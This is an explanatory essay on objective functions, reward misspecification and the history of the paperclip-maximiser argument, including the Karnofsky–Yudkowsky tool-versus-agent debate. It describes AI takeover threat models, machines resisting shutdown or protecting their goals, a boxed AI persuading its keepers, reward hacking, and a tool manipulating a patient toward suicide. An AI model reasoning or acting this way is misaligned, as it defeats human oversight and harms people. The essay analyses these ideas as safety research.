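# Well-Defined and Ill-Defined Objectives: The Argument Behind the Paperclip Maximiser

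## What is a utility function, and when is it well defined?

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that somebody prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose, philosophers use them to work out how a rational person ought to choose, and engineers use them to build software that chooses. The engineers' version is a kind of objective function, a rule that gives a number to each candidate action or outcome. The part of a program that searches for the action or outcome with the highest (or lowest) number is called the optimiser.

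These definitions matter to a long-running argument about artificial intelligence. The paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, has a goal stated in ordinary English, while the optimising software that people run has a formula. Whether this difference is important depends on what a formula gives an optimiser that a phrase does not.

### How an optimiser uses a formula

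Many optimising programs share the form

f(x) = h(g(x))

Here x is an action, g predicts what will happen if the program takes it, and h scores the predicted result. For a program that aims a cannon, x is the angle of the barrel, g computes where the ball will land, h measures how far that is from the target, and the optimiser looks for the angle with the lowest score. Minimising a score is equivalent to maximising its negative.

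Different fields use different names for a utility function, which causes some confusion. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists several names for roughly the same thing: cost in motion planning, fitness in evolutionary algorithms, and utility in utility theory. Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it numbers for its behaviour. Each number is called a reward, and their total is called the return.

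Suppose a route planner compares two routes. Route A takes 30 minutes and has a crash risk of 2 in a million, while Route B takes 25 minutes and has a risk of 10 in a million. These figures come from g. Human judgement enters through h, which the programmer defines as minutes plus w times the risk per million. The planner picks the route with the lower total.

| Weight | Route A | Route B | Choice |
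|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 30 + 2 = 32 | 25 + 10 = 35 | A |
| w = 0.5 | 30 + 1 = 31 | 25 + 5 = 30 | B |

Route B saves five minutes and adds eight in a million to the risk of a crash, so the choice changes at w = 5/8. The planner has no step for checking whether 0.5 is the right weight. A faster computer or a better search algorithm would let it compare more roads, but it would still trade minutes against crashes at the same rate.

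One could take that rate from official figures. The US Department of Transportation (2021), in guidance it has since updated, values preventing one expected death at $14.2 million for 2025. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists a value from federal guidance of $21.80 for an hour of local personal travel. A one-in-a-million risk of death is then worth $14.20, or about 39 minutes. If every crash killed one person, w would be 39 and route A would win easily. If one crash in a hundred killed one person, and injuries counted for nothing, w would be about 0.39 and route B would win. So even with both government values, somebody still has to decide what counts as a crash and which harms to include.

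Designers often choose an objective less formally. Knox and colleagues reviewed published work on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and heard from researchers behind eight publications how they had chosen their reward functions. In all eight cases, they had written a weighted sum and then adjusted it by trial and error until the trained program drove acceptably.

### Expected utility

A crash on route B is possible but unlikely, so the planner has to score a gamble. The standard way is to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up:

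EU(x) = Σ p(o | x) · u(o)

where p(o | x) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action x, and u(o) is that outcome's utility. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest total. The route planner is a small example, with the sign reversed. Setting w = 1 amounts to treating a crash as a loss of a million minutes, a little under two years. Setting w = 0.5 makes it 347 days. Few people who would happily type "0.5" into a settings file would be equally happy to sign their name to the 347 days.

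The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to explain the usual method for assigning the numbers in u. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. We then offer the person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and raise the chance of Cardiff until they no longer prefer either option. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

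In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that this works whenever a person's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions:

- The person can compare any two options.
- The preferences never run in a circle.
- For any option that ranks between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as it.
- Mixing the same third prospect into two options, at the same odds, never changes which of them the person prefers.

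If preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function under which the preferred option always has the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and unit of its scale can be chosen freely.

The theorem derives a utility function from existing preferences. It does not say which preferences to have, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. The theorem also requires that every pair of outcomes can be compared. The encyclopedia suggests that a reasonable person might be unable to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues for building AI around utility functions partly because incomplete or circular preferences pick out no best outcome. That is a fair reason to want consistent preferences, but it does not show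 that anyone has them. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, cite experiments in which people systematically violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and conclude that even a single person rarely has a coherent utility function.

*What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a forum discussion among AI safety researchers, includes the observation that practically anything can be modelled as maximising some utility function if the function is chosen after seeing the behaviour. Saying that a machine "has a utility function" may therefore mean that its code contains one, or only that an observer could construct one to fit its behaviour. Some people argue that consistency will push capable machines towards maximising a utility function. Their arguments are about behaviour, and leave open whether anybody has written the function down.

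### When no one has written h

If a user instead asks the route planner for a pleasant drive, g can still predict the time, the traffic and the number of junctions. But nobody has supplied an h that turns those predictions into a number for pleasantness, so the optimiser has nothing to minimise.

The idea that a problem needs a test before a machine can work on it is about as old as artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, called a problem well defined if there is a test that confirms a correct solution in a finite number of steps (*The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, 1956). He wanted methods that worked backwards from the test alone. He later wrote that such methods use no general common-sense knowledge, and that the approach did not look promising even at the time (*Commentary on "The inversion ..."*, 1982). In the 1956 paper, McCarthy also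 acknowledged that some worthwhile problems are not well defined, such as a problem with more or less satisfactory answers and no way to tell, in reasonable time, whether the current answer could be improved.

That standard is strict, and plenty of ordinary route planning would fail it. A weaker standard is enough for an objective function, which is well defined if a stated procedure returns a definite number in every case the optimiser may consider. The number need not be a good one, and finding the best x may be too slow to be practical. An objective is ill defined if it exists only in words and nobody has given a procedure that covers every case.

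### Four faults

An objective is ill defined if no procedure assigns numbers to outcomes. "A pleasant drive" has this problem until somebody specifies how to score drives, which is often possible despite the vague wording. Quercia, Schifanella and Aiello (2014) did something similar for walkers in *The Shortest Path to Happiness*. They used a website that showed people two London street scenes at a time and asked which looked more beautiful, quiet and happy, then built routes from the votes. The recommended routes took a few minutes longer than the shortest ones, but people perceived them as more pleasant.

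The votes are a proxy, though, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want. Another team could have chosen a different proxy, since a street that is pleasant to walk along may be unpleasant to drive on, and the word "pleasant" doesn't settle which team is right. Even much less subjective language leaves room for interpretation. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) describes an experiment in which fifty-two programmers each automated the enforcement of simple speed limits. Run on the same driving data, their programs issued noticeably different numbers and types of citations.

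**A reward function may be meaningful only for familiar cases.** In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths. Her reward function favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass, and it depends on a classifier that recognises the kinds of ground she expects. When the robot meets lava, the classifier produces a meaningless label, which results in an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive straight in. Alice never decided what lava was worth, but her code still returns a number for it, and the optimiser treats that number like any other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated the scenario in a grid world with lava only on the test map, and a robot that took its reward function literally went through the lava.

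A reward function can give outcomes exact numbers and still rank them wrongly. Knox and colleagues used nine published reward functions for self-driving to score two trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash a higher score.

They then asked how rarely a car would have to crash for each function to score driving above staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine allowed a crash rate 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply. Leniency also has a practical excuse, because a program that faces a heavy crash penalty early in training may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a light penalty and raise it to its true value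 as the driving improves.

The choice of reward function affects how safely a car drives. In simulated dense traffic, *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) found collision rates of about 62% with two simpler reward functions and 38.8% with one that also scored risk. That is a large improvement, but the lower rate is still far too high for safe driving. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), no existing safety standard defines safety in a form that a driving reward function could use, so designers have to write their own definitions. The phrase "safe driving" is ill defined. Writing a formula for it fixes that problem, but the formula may rank outcomes wrongly.

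An instruction can be precise and still have this fault. Hibbard's example is a chief executive who tells a powerful AI to maximise profits. Accountants have procedures for computing profit, but the figure omits everything a human manager would take for granted, such as not killing anyone.

This fault often arises through Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure which tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises it. Good drivers usually keep to the middle of the lane, so some designers reward doing so. In the racing game, the programs trained with such a reward kept to the centre of the track even where that wasn't the best line.

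**The number measures a sensor reading instead of the world.** In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert walked slowly through Berlin pulling a handcart with 99 phones in it. As CNN reported, Google Maps showed traffic jams on streets that look empty in Weckert's video. A planner that avoids slow roads would have steered around them even if its formula was flawless, because the travel times in the formula were estimated from the phones in the cart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar example with a robot, in which some patches of ground look like grass to one sensor and like the target to another. If the robot's reward depends on only one of the sensors, it can head for the wrong place.

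"A pleasant drive" is ill defined. Alice's objective is also ill defined for lava, although this is hard to see from her code. A reward function that ranks a crash above a parked car is misspecified, meaning that it is well defined but does not rank outcomes as its makers would. A traffic score that a handcart can distort is also misspecified. "Ill-specified" covers all of these cases, and much of the literature uses a single broad term like it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call both the lava and the disagreeing sensors cases of misspecified reward. Maier and colleagues use "misspecification" for the vagueness of human preferences, for objectives that training data determine in only some situations, and for proxies that differ from the real goal.

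People who call an objective "ill-defined" may be worried about different things. With "a pleasant drive", an optimiser has nothing to search until someone supplies a function, so a stronger optimiser is no threat by itself. The worry is who supplies the function and what it leaves out. In the lava example, the danger depends on whether the machine leaves the conditions its makers had in mind, so no amount of testing on grass and dirt will reveal it. In the driving rewards example, the function is complete and the search works as intended, so a better optimiser produces the crash more reliably.

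## Where did the paperclip maximiser come from, and what is it used to argue?

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined machine, far more capable than any person, whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth into paperclip factories, and people die because it has another use for the matter they are made of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who had co-founded a small AI research institute, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, published versions of the idea within five months of each other in 2003. In Bostrom's version, programmers give the machine the wrong goal. In the version Yudkowsky says he intended, they choose a sensible goal and the machine ends up with a different one.

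### Before the paperclips

Stories about obedient machines with badly worded orders are older than AI research. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI risk includes Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which robots follow a rule "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise people who resist. The rule leaves "harm" ill defined, and the robots act on a definition no human would have chosen.

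In December 1998, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were already arguing on a public email list about the goals of superintelligent machines. Bostrom wrote that a clever enough being should be able to recognise good and bad but might not be motivated to act on that knowledge. He therefore wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, including one to value human survival highly.

Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted designers to have the machine look for correct moral answers, because any particular values they installed were likely to go wrong. "Would you care to define 'human' for me?" he asked. He then described a machine whose definition of "human" is too rigid. It keeps people alive for billions of years but forbids them to copy their minds into computers or even to relieve their own boredom.

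This complaint about ill-specified objectives predates the paperclip maximiser by more than four years. But Yudkowsky used it to argue for leaving morality to the machines, in the hope that they would converge on the truth. By December 2004, he had given up that hope and was writing about how he had come to be so mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

The part of the story about atoms came from the same mailing-list debates. In March 1999 a contributor, Billy Brown, wrote that he couldn't see a superintelligence caring about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom (1999) asked why not, arguing that if the machine was better off with our atoms than without them, "however slightly", everyone could end up dead unless people had been wise enough to make sure it was ethical.

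### The texts of 2003

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical future technology, about the kind of hostile AI that disturbed him. It would have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems stupid only because we judge it with all our moral faculties. He did not explain there how a machine might come to have such a goal.

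Bostrom presented *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) at a conference in Baden-Baden that began in late July, and put it on his website at about the same time. He mentions paperclips twice in the paper, first in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. One difference is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A machine's sole goal could be something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal.

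The second time, he suggests a cause. A well-meaning team of programmers might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the machine might then turn "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. He does not say what the programmers were trying to achieve.

It is unclear who thought of paperclips first. Yudkowsky's message came more than four months before the conference, but Bostrom must have written the paper some time before he presented it. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky on two other points but credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky said on a podcast in 2018 that, as far as he knew, the idea was his. He remembered describing it in an earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find that message. Nobody seems to have found it.

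An earlier version of the entry *paperclip maximizer* on the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, credited Bostrom with the first description. The later version, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, credits Yudkowsky with the first mention. The two men knew each other's work and could easily have discussed the example in private, so the dates of the surviving texts cannot show who thought of it first.

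### Wrong goal, or lost goal?

AI researchers distinguish two ways a trained system can end up with a bad goal. Outer alignment fails when the training objective doesn't match what people want. Inner alignment fails when the system's own goals don't match the training objective. Bostrom's programmers have an outer alignment problem, because they designed a bad goal. According to Multicore and colleagues, many people took the paperclip maximiser to be a lesson about outer alignment, but Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a failure of inner alignment.

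In Yudkowsky's version, a company tries to teach its AI something sensible, perhaps to obey orders safely, and the AI seems to learn it. But training has accidentally given the AI a different goal, which has little to do with what the company wanted. The most efficient way to satisfy that goal, per gram of matter, might be to make enormous numbers of some tiny molecular structure, which might happen to be shaped like a paperclip even though nobody asked for paperclips. The wiki's editors renamed the machine a "squiggle maximiser" to stop readers from thinking of office supplies.

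The early texts give little evidence that this was the original point. The passage from March 2003 mentions neither molecules nor training. In February 2004, Yudkowsky told another mailing list that people who want something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", which sounds more like a warning about choosing the wrong goal.

Bill Hibbard had proposed that AI should learn to value human happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. By 2006, Yudkowsky had objected that a powerful system trained in this way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, and said the fault was general to the kinds of training Hibbard proposed. Hibbard (2006) denied that Yudkowsky had demonstrated a general problem. The idea that training can produce the wrong goal is therefore at least twenty years old, whichever idea the first paperclip example was meant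 to illustrate.

The two versions call for different remedies. Designers can try to replace a badly chosen goal with a better one, but even a perfect objective might not help if training produces some other goal. People often object that no one would be foolish enough to build a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. That is a reasonable reply to the first version, at least when taken literally, but not to the second, in which the machine acquires its goal through training without anyone intending it.

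In the 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested that people could reduce the risk from clumsy wording by asking a superintelligence to work out what they really meant. But this only works if the machine is already disposed to help, so he regarded the choice of its top-level goal as "of the utmost importance".

### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry, gives the machine an explicit utility function. It is the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If paperclip i lasts for tᵢ seconds, then

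U = Σ tᵢ

and the machine picks the action with the highest expected U. Ten paperclips that each last a minute are worth 600, as is one paperclip that lasts ten minutes. The machine need not be able to find the best possible plan. Given any two actions whose consequences it has worked out, it prefers the one that it expects to lead to more paperclips.

The argument for danger needs more than this function. It has four premises:

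1. Goals and intelligence can vary independently, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal.
2. For most final goals, it helps to gain resources and to avoid being switched off.
3. The machine's final goal leaves out most of what people value.
4. The machine is strong enough to prevail over people who try to stop it.

If all four are true, the machine will take resources that people need to live, and people will be unable to prevent it.

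**Independence.** Premise 1, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that becoming more intelligent would not by itself lead a machine to abandon a misguided goal. In the 2004 exchange, Keith Henson suggested that a machine might think about what paperclips are for. It might switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers, which hold paper together better, and finally give up on paper and make magnetic media. Yudkowsky replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Learning what paperclips are for would change a machine's plans only if it cared about that purpose.

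That is a good answer, but it shows only that such a machine is possible. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) accepted this much in his reply to a similar list of premises by Yudkowsky. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the rest of the first premise too full of jargon to judge.

A harder question is which goals are likely in the machines that people actually build. The forum essay *will artificial superintelligence kill us* discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a practical orthogonality thesis, which concerns the values of systems that learn from human writing. Even if the orthogonality thesis is true of all possible minds, systems trained on the internet could still pick up something like human values, including popular ones such as a love of cute cats.

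**Resources and survival.** Premise 2 is usually called instrumental convergence, because machines with different final goals would converge on the same means. Suppose a machine expects to make a million paperclips if it stays on and none if someone switches it off, and it puts the chance of being switched off at 1%. Removing that chance raises its expected output by 10,000 paperclips. The machine therefore gains from any method of preventing shutdown that reduces its output by less than that. The calculation is the same if we replace paperclips with digits of pi or cured patients.

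Bostrom used similar reasoning to argue that a machine would protect its goal. The machine would evaluate every option by its current goals, and changing those goals would usually serve them badly. He applied this argument to machines with "a clearly identified top goal", and noted that humans, with their many competing drives, may not have one. He also thought the argument was a good reason to give machines such a goal, since a machine that started out friendly would then stay friendly.

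The word "most" in premise 2 is hard to define because there is no agreed way to count possible goals. A machine whose goal is to be switched off by noon has no reason to resist being switched off, and one whose goal is to make ten paperclips by Friday has much less use for extra resources than one whose goal is to make as many as possible. Premise 2 is therefore best read as a claim about goals for which more resources or more time would always help.

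The paperclip maximiser is deadly because its utility function contains no term for people. A machine built to promote human flourishing would also seek resources and avoid being switched off, but people might be glad of both. An ill-specified objective therefore enters the argument at premise 3. Programmers write down a goal that omits something important, and the machine pursues it as written. In Yudkowsky's version, training makes the same premise true without anyone writing down a bad goal.

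The paperclip goal looks misspecified in the sense used in the previous section. Once someone has defined "paperclip", the formula above gives a number for every outcome, but it does not rank outcomes as any sane designer would. Until then, the goal is ill defined. In 2012, critics argued that this gap between a phrase and a formula undermines the whole comparison with real software.

Worthier goals can have the same fault. Multicore and colleagues mention a machine that eliminates cancer by vaporising everyone who could get it, and another that turns all available matter into computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

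The danger from a machine depends much less on how many goals it has than on what they are. People sometimes object that no intelligent being would care about only one thing, and Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that the single goal just makes the example easier to explain. People would be no safer with a machine that scored each paperclip at 2, each staple at 3 and each giant mechanical clock at 1,000, and had a hundred more terms. This is correct as long as none of the terms is about people. If one of them is human welfare, with enough weight, the result could be very different.

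In *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that the outcome would be so bleak and suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". It would contain a lot of science and engineering, since Yudkowsky also expects the machine to do whatever research it needs to colonise galaxies efficiently. But the science would last only while it was useful for making paperclips, and the goal doesn't require humans to do it or be around to enjoy it.

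**Strength.** Without premise 4, the machine would cause only a costly industrial accident. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might have no rivals, and that even one confined to a text-only terminal might persuade its keepers to let it out. In the usual version of the story, the machine improves its own intelligence because a smarter machine would make more paperclips, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Multicore and colleagues also describe a slower route, in which society automates so much that a less capable machine can take over with a fairly narrow trick.

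Whether any machine could do this depends on how quickly AI improves, what defences people have and who else controls comparable systems, none of which depends on the goal being paperclips.

### From a conference paper to a browser game

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the example to a much larger audience. In the book, an AI manages a factory with the final goal of maximising paperclip production. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, September 2014) opens with a superintelligence that "just wants more paper clips". Chen explains that Bostrom invented it to expose flaws in how people think about such machines, which they tend to imagine as particularly clever maths nerds.

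The factory has since become part of the standard story. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 profile of Bostrom, describes a system told to improve a paperclip factory's output, then finishes the story with a quotation from the 2003 paper. But in that paper Bostrom mentioned no such task, only a big mistake by programmers, which could mean almost anything. Adding the factory turns the mistake into an ordinary business instruction that a machine follows too far. Yudkowsky has complained about this reading.

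The computer scientist Stuart Russell often makes the point with King Midas, including in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, gets his wish, and finds that he can no longer eat. The story has an advantage over the paperclip example because it's easy to imagine someone making Midas's wish. But Midas gets exactly what he asked for, so his story illustrates only a badly chosen goal.

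In October 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that begins with a button marked "Make Paperclip". Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a critical essay from that November, describes how the player buys machines that make paperclips automatically, earns money from a program that learns to dominate the stock market, and later deploys flying advertisements called HypnoDrones, until eventually the whole universe becomes a paperclip factory.

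The game has an advantage over the written versions because it puts the player in the machine's place. A counter at the top of the screen shows the number of paperclips, so the objective is very well defined. Players understand that their success is bad for the game's humans, but they keep clicking because the number goes up. This illustrates the difference between knowing what people value and being motivated by it.

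Journalists used the game to introduce the argument about AI. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* quoted the 2003 passage about well-meaning programmers and described the machine as lacking "an explicit overarching sense of being pro-human". Know Your Meme, a catalogue of internet jokes and crazes, now also has an entry on the example, titled *Paperclip Maximizer*.

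### The case that advocates make now

Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out its current position in *The Problem* (2024). It argues five points: AI will not stop at the human level; superintelligent AI is very likely to be goal-oriented; it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals; building it would be lethally dangerous; and a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe.

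Much of this matches the four premises, but the claim about goals is stronger. According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have a terrible goal. MIRI argues that it very probably would if researchers built it with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", and better wording of the request would not prevent this.

MIRI also argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, and that our inability to predict the details doesn't make good outcomes as likely as bad ones. The second point is true, but developers don't pick goals at random. They train systems towards particular behaviour and test the results. The argument therefore depends on how much control training gives developers over a system's goals, which a later section considers.

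MIRI's evidence on how strong AI could become includes AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating every human player. MIRI also points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. These are good reasons to doubt that human ability is the upper limit. They aren't enough to predict how a conflict between people and a machine would go, because that also depends on what each side controls at the start.

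MIRI puts the probability of human extinction at upwards of 90% without an aggressive policy response soon, and it wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In 2003, by contrast, Bostrom recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because he thought it would probably arrive sooner or later and could protect people from other dangers, such as nanotechnology weapons.

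Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026). He worries that AI systems are rewarded in training for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is reward hacking, or scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

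Christiano's concern combines the two versions of the paperclip story. The score is a misspecified objective, as in Bostrom's version, because a system can score highly without being helpful. If the system comes to pursue the score itself, it has also acquired a goal its developers did not intend, as in Yudkowsky's version. It is also much easier to imagine a company making this mistake than asking a superintelligence for unlimited paperclips.

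### Is the story really about people?

Some critics think the paperclip maximiser reveals more about human fears than about AI. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that a machine which pursues growth at any cost behaves much like a technology company. He suggested that when people in Silicon Valley imagine a superintelligence, they imagine unrestrained capitalism. Another explanation, based on evolution, is that our ancestors had good reason to fear predators and hostile tribes, and a powerful mind with strange goals may trigger the same fear.

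The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a more specific complaint about the discussions that Yudkowsky inspired. The AIs in them often look rather like utilitarians, determined to fill the universe with as much of one thing as possible, and in *Being nicer than Clippy* Carlsmith observes that the humans can look much the same. The AIs want to cover the galaxies in paperclips and the humans want to cover them in "Fun", so the future becomes a fight over whose favourite pattern wins. People who accept this picture assume, without argument, that a powerful agent's goals are unlimited in scale.

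The usual reply is that the story isolates one premise, that an artificial mind need not have human motives. Bostrom used paperclips to stop readers from assuming that it would have them, because making paperclips is about as far from a human ambition as one can get. The goal suggests neither malice nor greed, so a reader who accepts that the machine would still be dangerous has accepted that a machine can be dangerous without either. Explaining why people find a premise frightening also does not show that it is false.

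This is a good defence of premise 1. It is less convincing for the other three premises, because the story assumes without evidence that the machine maximises without limit, that its goal leaves people out, and that no one can stop it. Chiang and Carlsmith object mostly to these assumptions.

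## Do existing AI systems maximise only exactly specified objectives?

In May 2012 two writers criticised the comparison between the paperclip maximiser and ordinary software. Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that most software only reports the best option it finds. A writer on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, argued that optimisers work on mathematical functions, and that the goals in stories about dangerous AI aren't functions.

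Developers have since built systems that neither critic described. They train these systems by optimising exact numbers at every stage, but a lot of vague human judgement goes into those numbers, and the finished systems take instructions in ordinary English.

### Report or execute

Karnofsky made his case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to Yudkowsky's institute. It became the most-upvoted article on LessWrong, according to the site's *Holden Karnofsky* page. His main example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

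Karnofsky described two kinds of program, tools and agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences of the best action and some alternatives to it, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can choose either second step if they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and Karnofsky thought this was possible in nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson gave its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with their scores.

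Karnofsky concluded that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone. Google Maps scores each route, but it isn't instructed to get the driver to take a high-scoring one. *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a later LessWrong discussion, includes a slightly different account, in which Google Maps does have a goal, but only that the pixels on the screen should show the shortest route. Anything that doesn't change those pixels is irrelevant to that goal.

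Karnofsky wanted an alternative to agents because he doubted that anyone could give an agent a safe utility function. He imagined that the institute had written a function it believed to be safe, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if somebody then switched on a superintelligence to maximise that function. With a tool, people could look at the plan before anyone carried it out.

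Yudkowsky replied that much software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate their own memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders much faster than anyone could approve them. We notice the programs that show us suggestions because those are the ones we look at.

It is also easy to turn a tool into an agent. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had discussed this by email a year earlier. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, asked whether it would be trivial to add a main loop that used the tool's predictions to maximise a utility function. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." Tallinn had imagined a loop that repeatedly queries the tool for which data packets to send over the internet to minimise atmospheric oxygen. Karnofsky was more worried about a human owner using the tool to take over the world.

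Developers now write such loops routinely. A coding agent is a program that sends a language model the state of a software project, runs the commands in the model's reply, sends back the results and repeats. Karnofsky was right that people can leave the loop out, but they often include it because approving every command is tedious.

### A formula or a phrase

The LessWrong author contrasted working optimisers with the utility functions in discussions of AI risk. Working optimisers, such as the route planner, find the x that gives the highest or lowest value of f(x) = h(g(x)). The utility functions in discussions of AI risk are about the real world, and people state them in natural language that conveys an intention. The author suspected that they might have no formal definition, and that building one into a machine could take a major breakthrough in the philosophy of mind.

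The author accepted that a program could be far better than any human at finding the maximum of a function, and useful for a very wide range of problems, but argued that it would still only be solving mathematical problems.

Karnofsky's distinction is about what happens after the search, and the LessWrong author's is about what the program searches for. The two are independent, and all four combinations now exist:

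| | Shows its answer to a person | Acts on its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal given as a formula** | Route planner | Self-driving car |
| **Goal given in ordinary words** | Chatbot that suggests a holiday | Coding agent with orders to fix a bug |

In 2012 the bottom row was almost empty. The paperclip maximiser belongs at the bottom right if its makers state its objective in English, and at the top right if they state it as a formula.

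One reader replied that a general-purpose machine would need a much more complicated function than a self-driving car, but that it would still be a function, and the vagueness only reflected difficult work still to be done. This is a reasonable view of a research programme, but it doesn't show that anyone can finish the work.

### Six lines of pseudocode

Karnofsky had already sketched a tool that starts from words. In one of his emails to Tallinn, he wrote a short outline of a program that he called the Google Maps AGI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do most of what people can do.) In simplified form, it looks like this:

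```
1  score = make_scoring_rule(user's request)
2  for each possible action:
3      outcome = predict(action, data)
4      value = score(outcome)
5      if value is the highest so far, remember this action
6  report the remembered action
```

Yudkowsky counted four parts of this program that nobody had explained how to write.

**Line 1** turns a request into a scoring rule, which is the same job as writing h for the route planner. Karnofsky described it as a function that understands what the speaker wants about as well as a human would. But understanding a request is a different skill from scoring every outcome. A friend who understands "a pleasant drive" can suggest a good road but probably couldn't score every road in the country.

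**Line 2** goes through every possible action. A route with 30 junctions and two choices at each has about a billion versions, and there are far more possible plans for curing a disease. Yudkowsky pointed out that real planners skip most of the possibilities and may return an answer that is only close to the best. The result then depends on both the scoring rule and which plans the search reaches.

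Line 3 predicts what each action will lead to. Karnofsky thought this was the only part that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and he pictured someone copying the human method of prediction into faster hardware. Tallinn said he was "definitely concerned" about this function. Yudkowsky doubted there was a single human method to copy, since people make their best predictions by doing research and inventing new methods.

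Lines 4 and 5, the only easy part of the program, do all the maximising. They calculate a number and compare it with the best so far.

In **line 6**, the program explains the winning plan to the user. The chess computer Deep Blue chose a move by searching billions of positions, and nobody could follow that search as an explanation. If users want a clearer explanation, somebody has to decide what counts as clear, and the program needs a way to score explanations too.

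Yudkowsky repeated a commenter's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine predicts that if it reports that death is near and certain, the patient will commit suicide, which removes the disease at no cost. Displaying a report is also an action, so a rule that favours the cheapest way to remove the disease would score displaying this one very highly.

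Yudkowsky objected more generally that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase too, and that it sounds safe mainly because nobody has expressed it mathematically. This is a strong reply to the pseudocode but a weaker one to the example of Google Maps, which worked well as a tool without anyone defining "tool".

Yudkowsky and the LessWrong author agreed that a goal stated in English is not yet a program. The LessWrong author doubted that anyone could build a machine with such a goal, while Yudkowsky expected people to try and to write down an exact but wrong goal.

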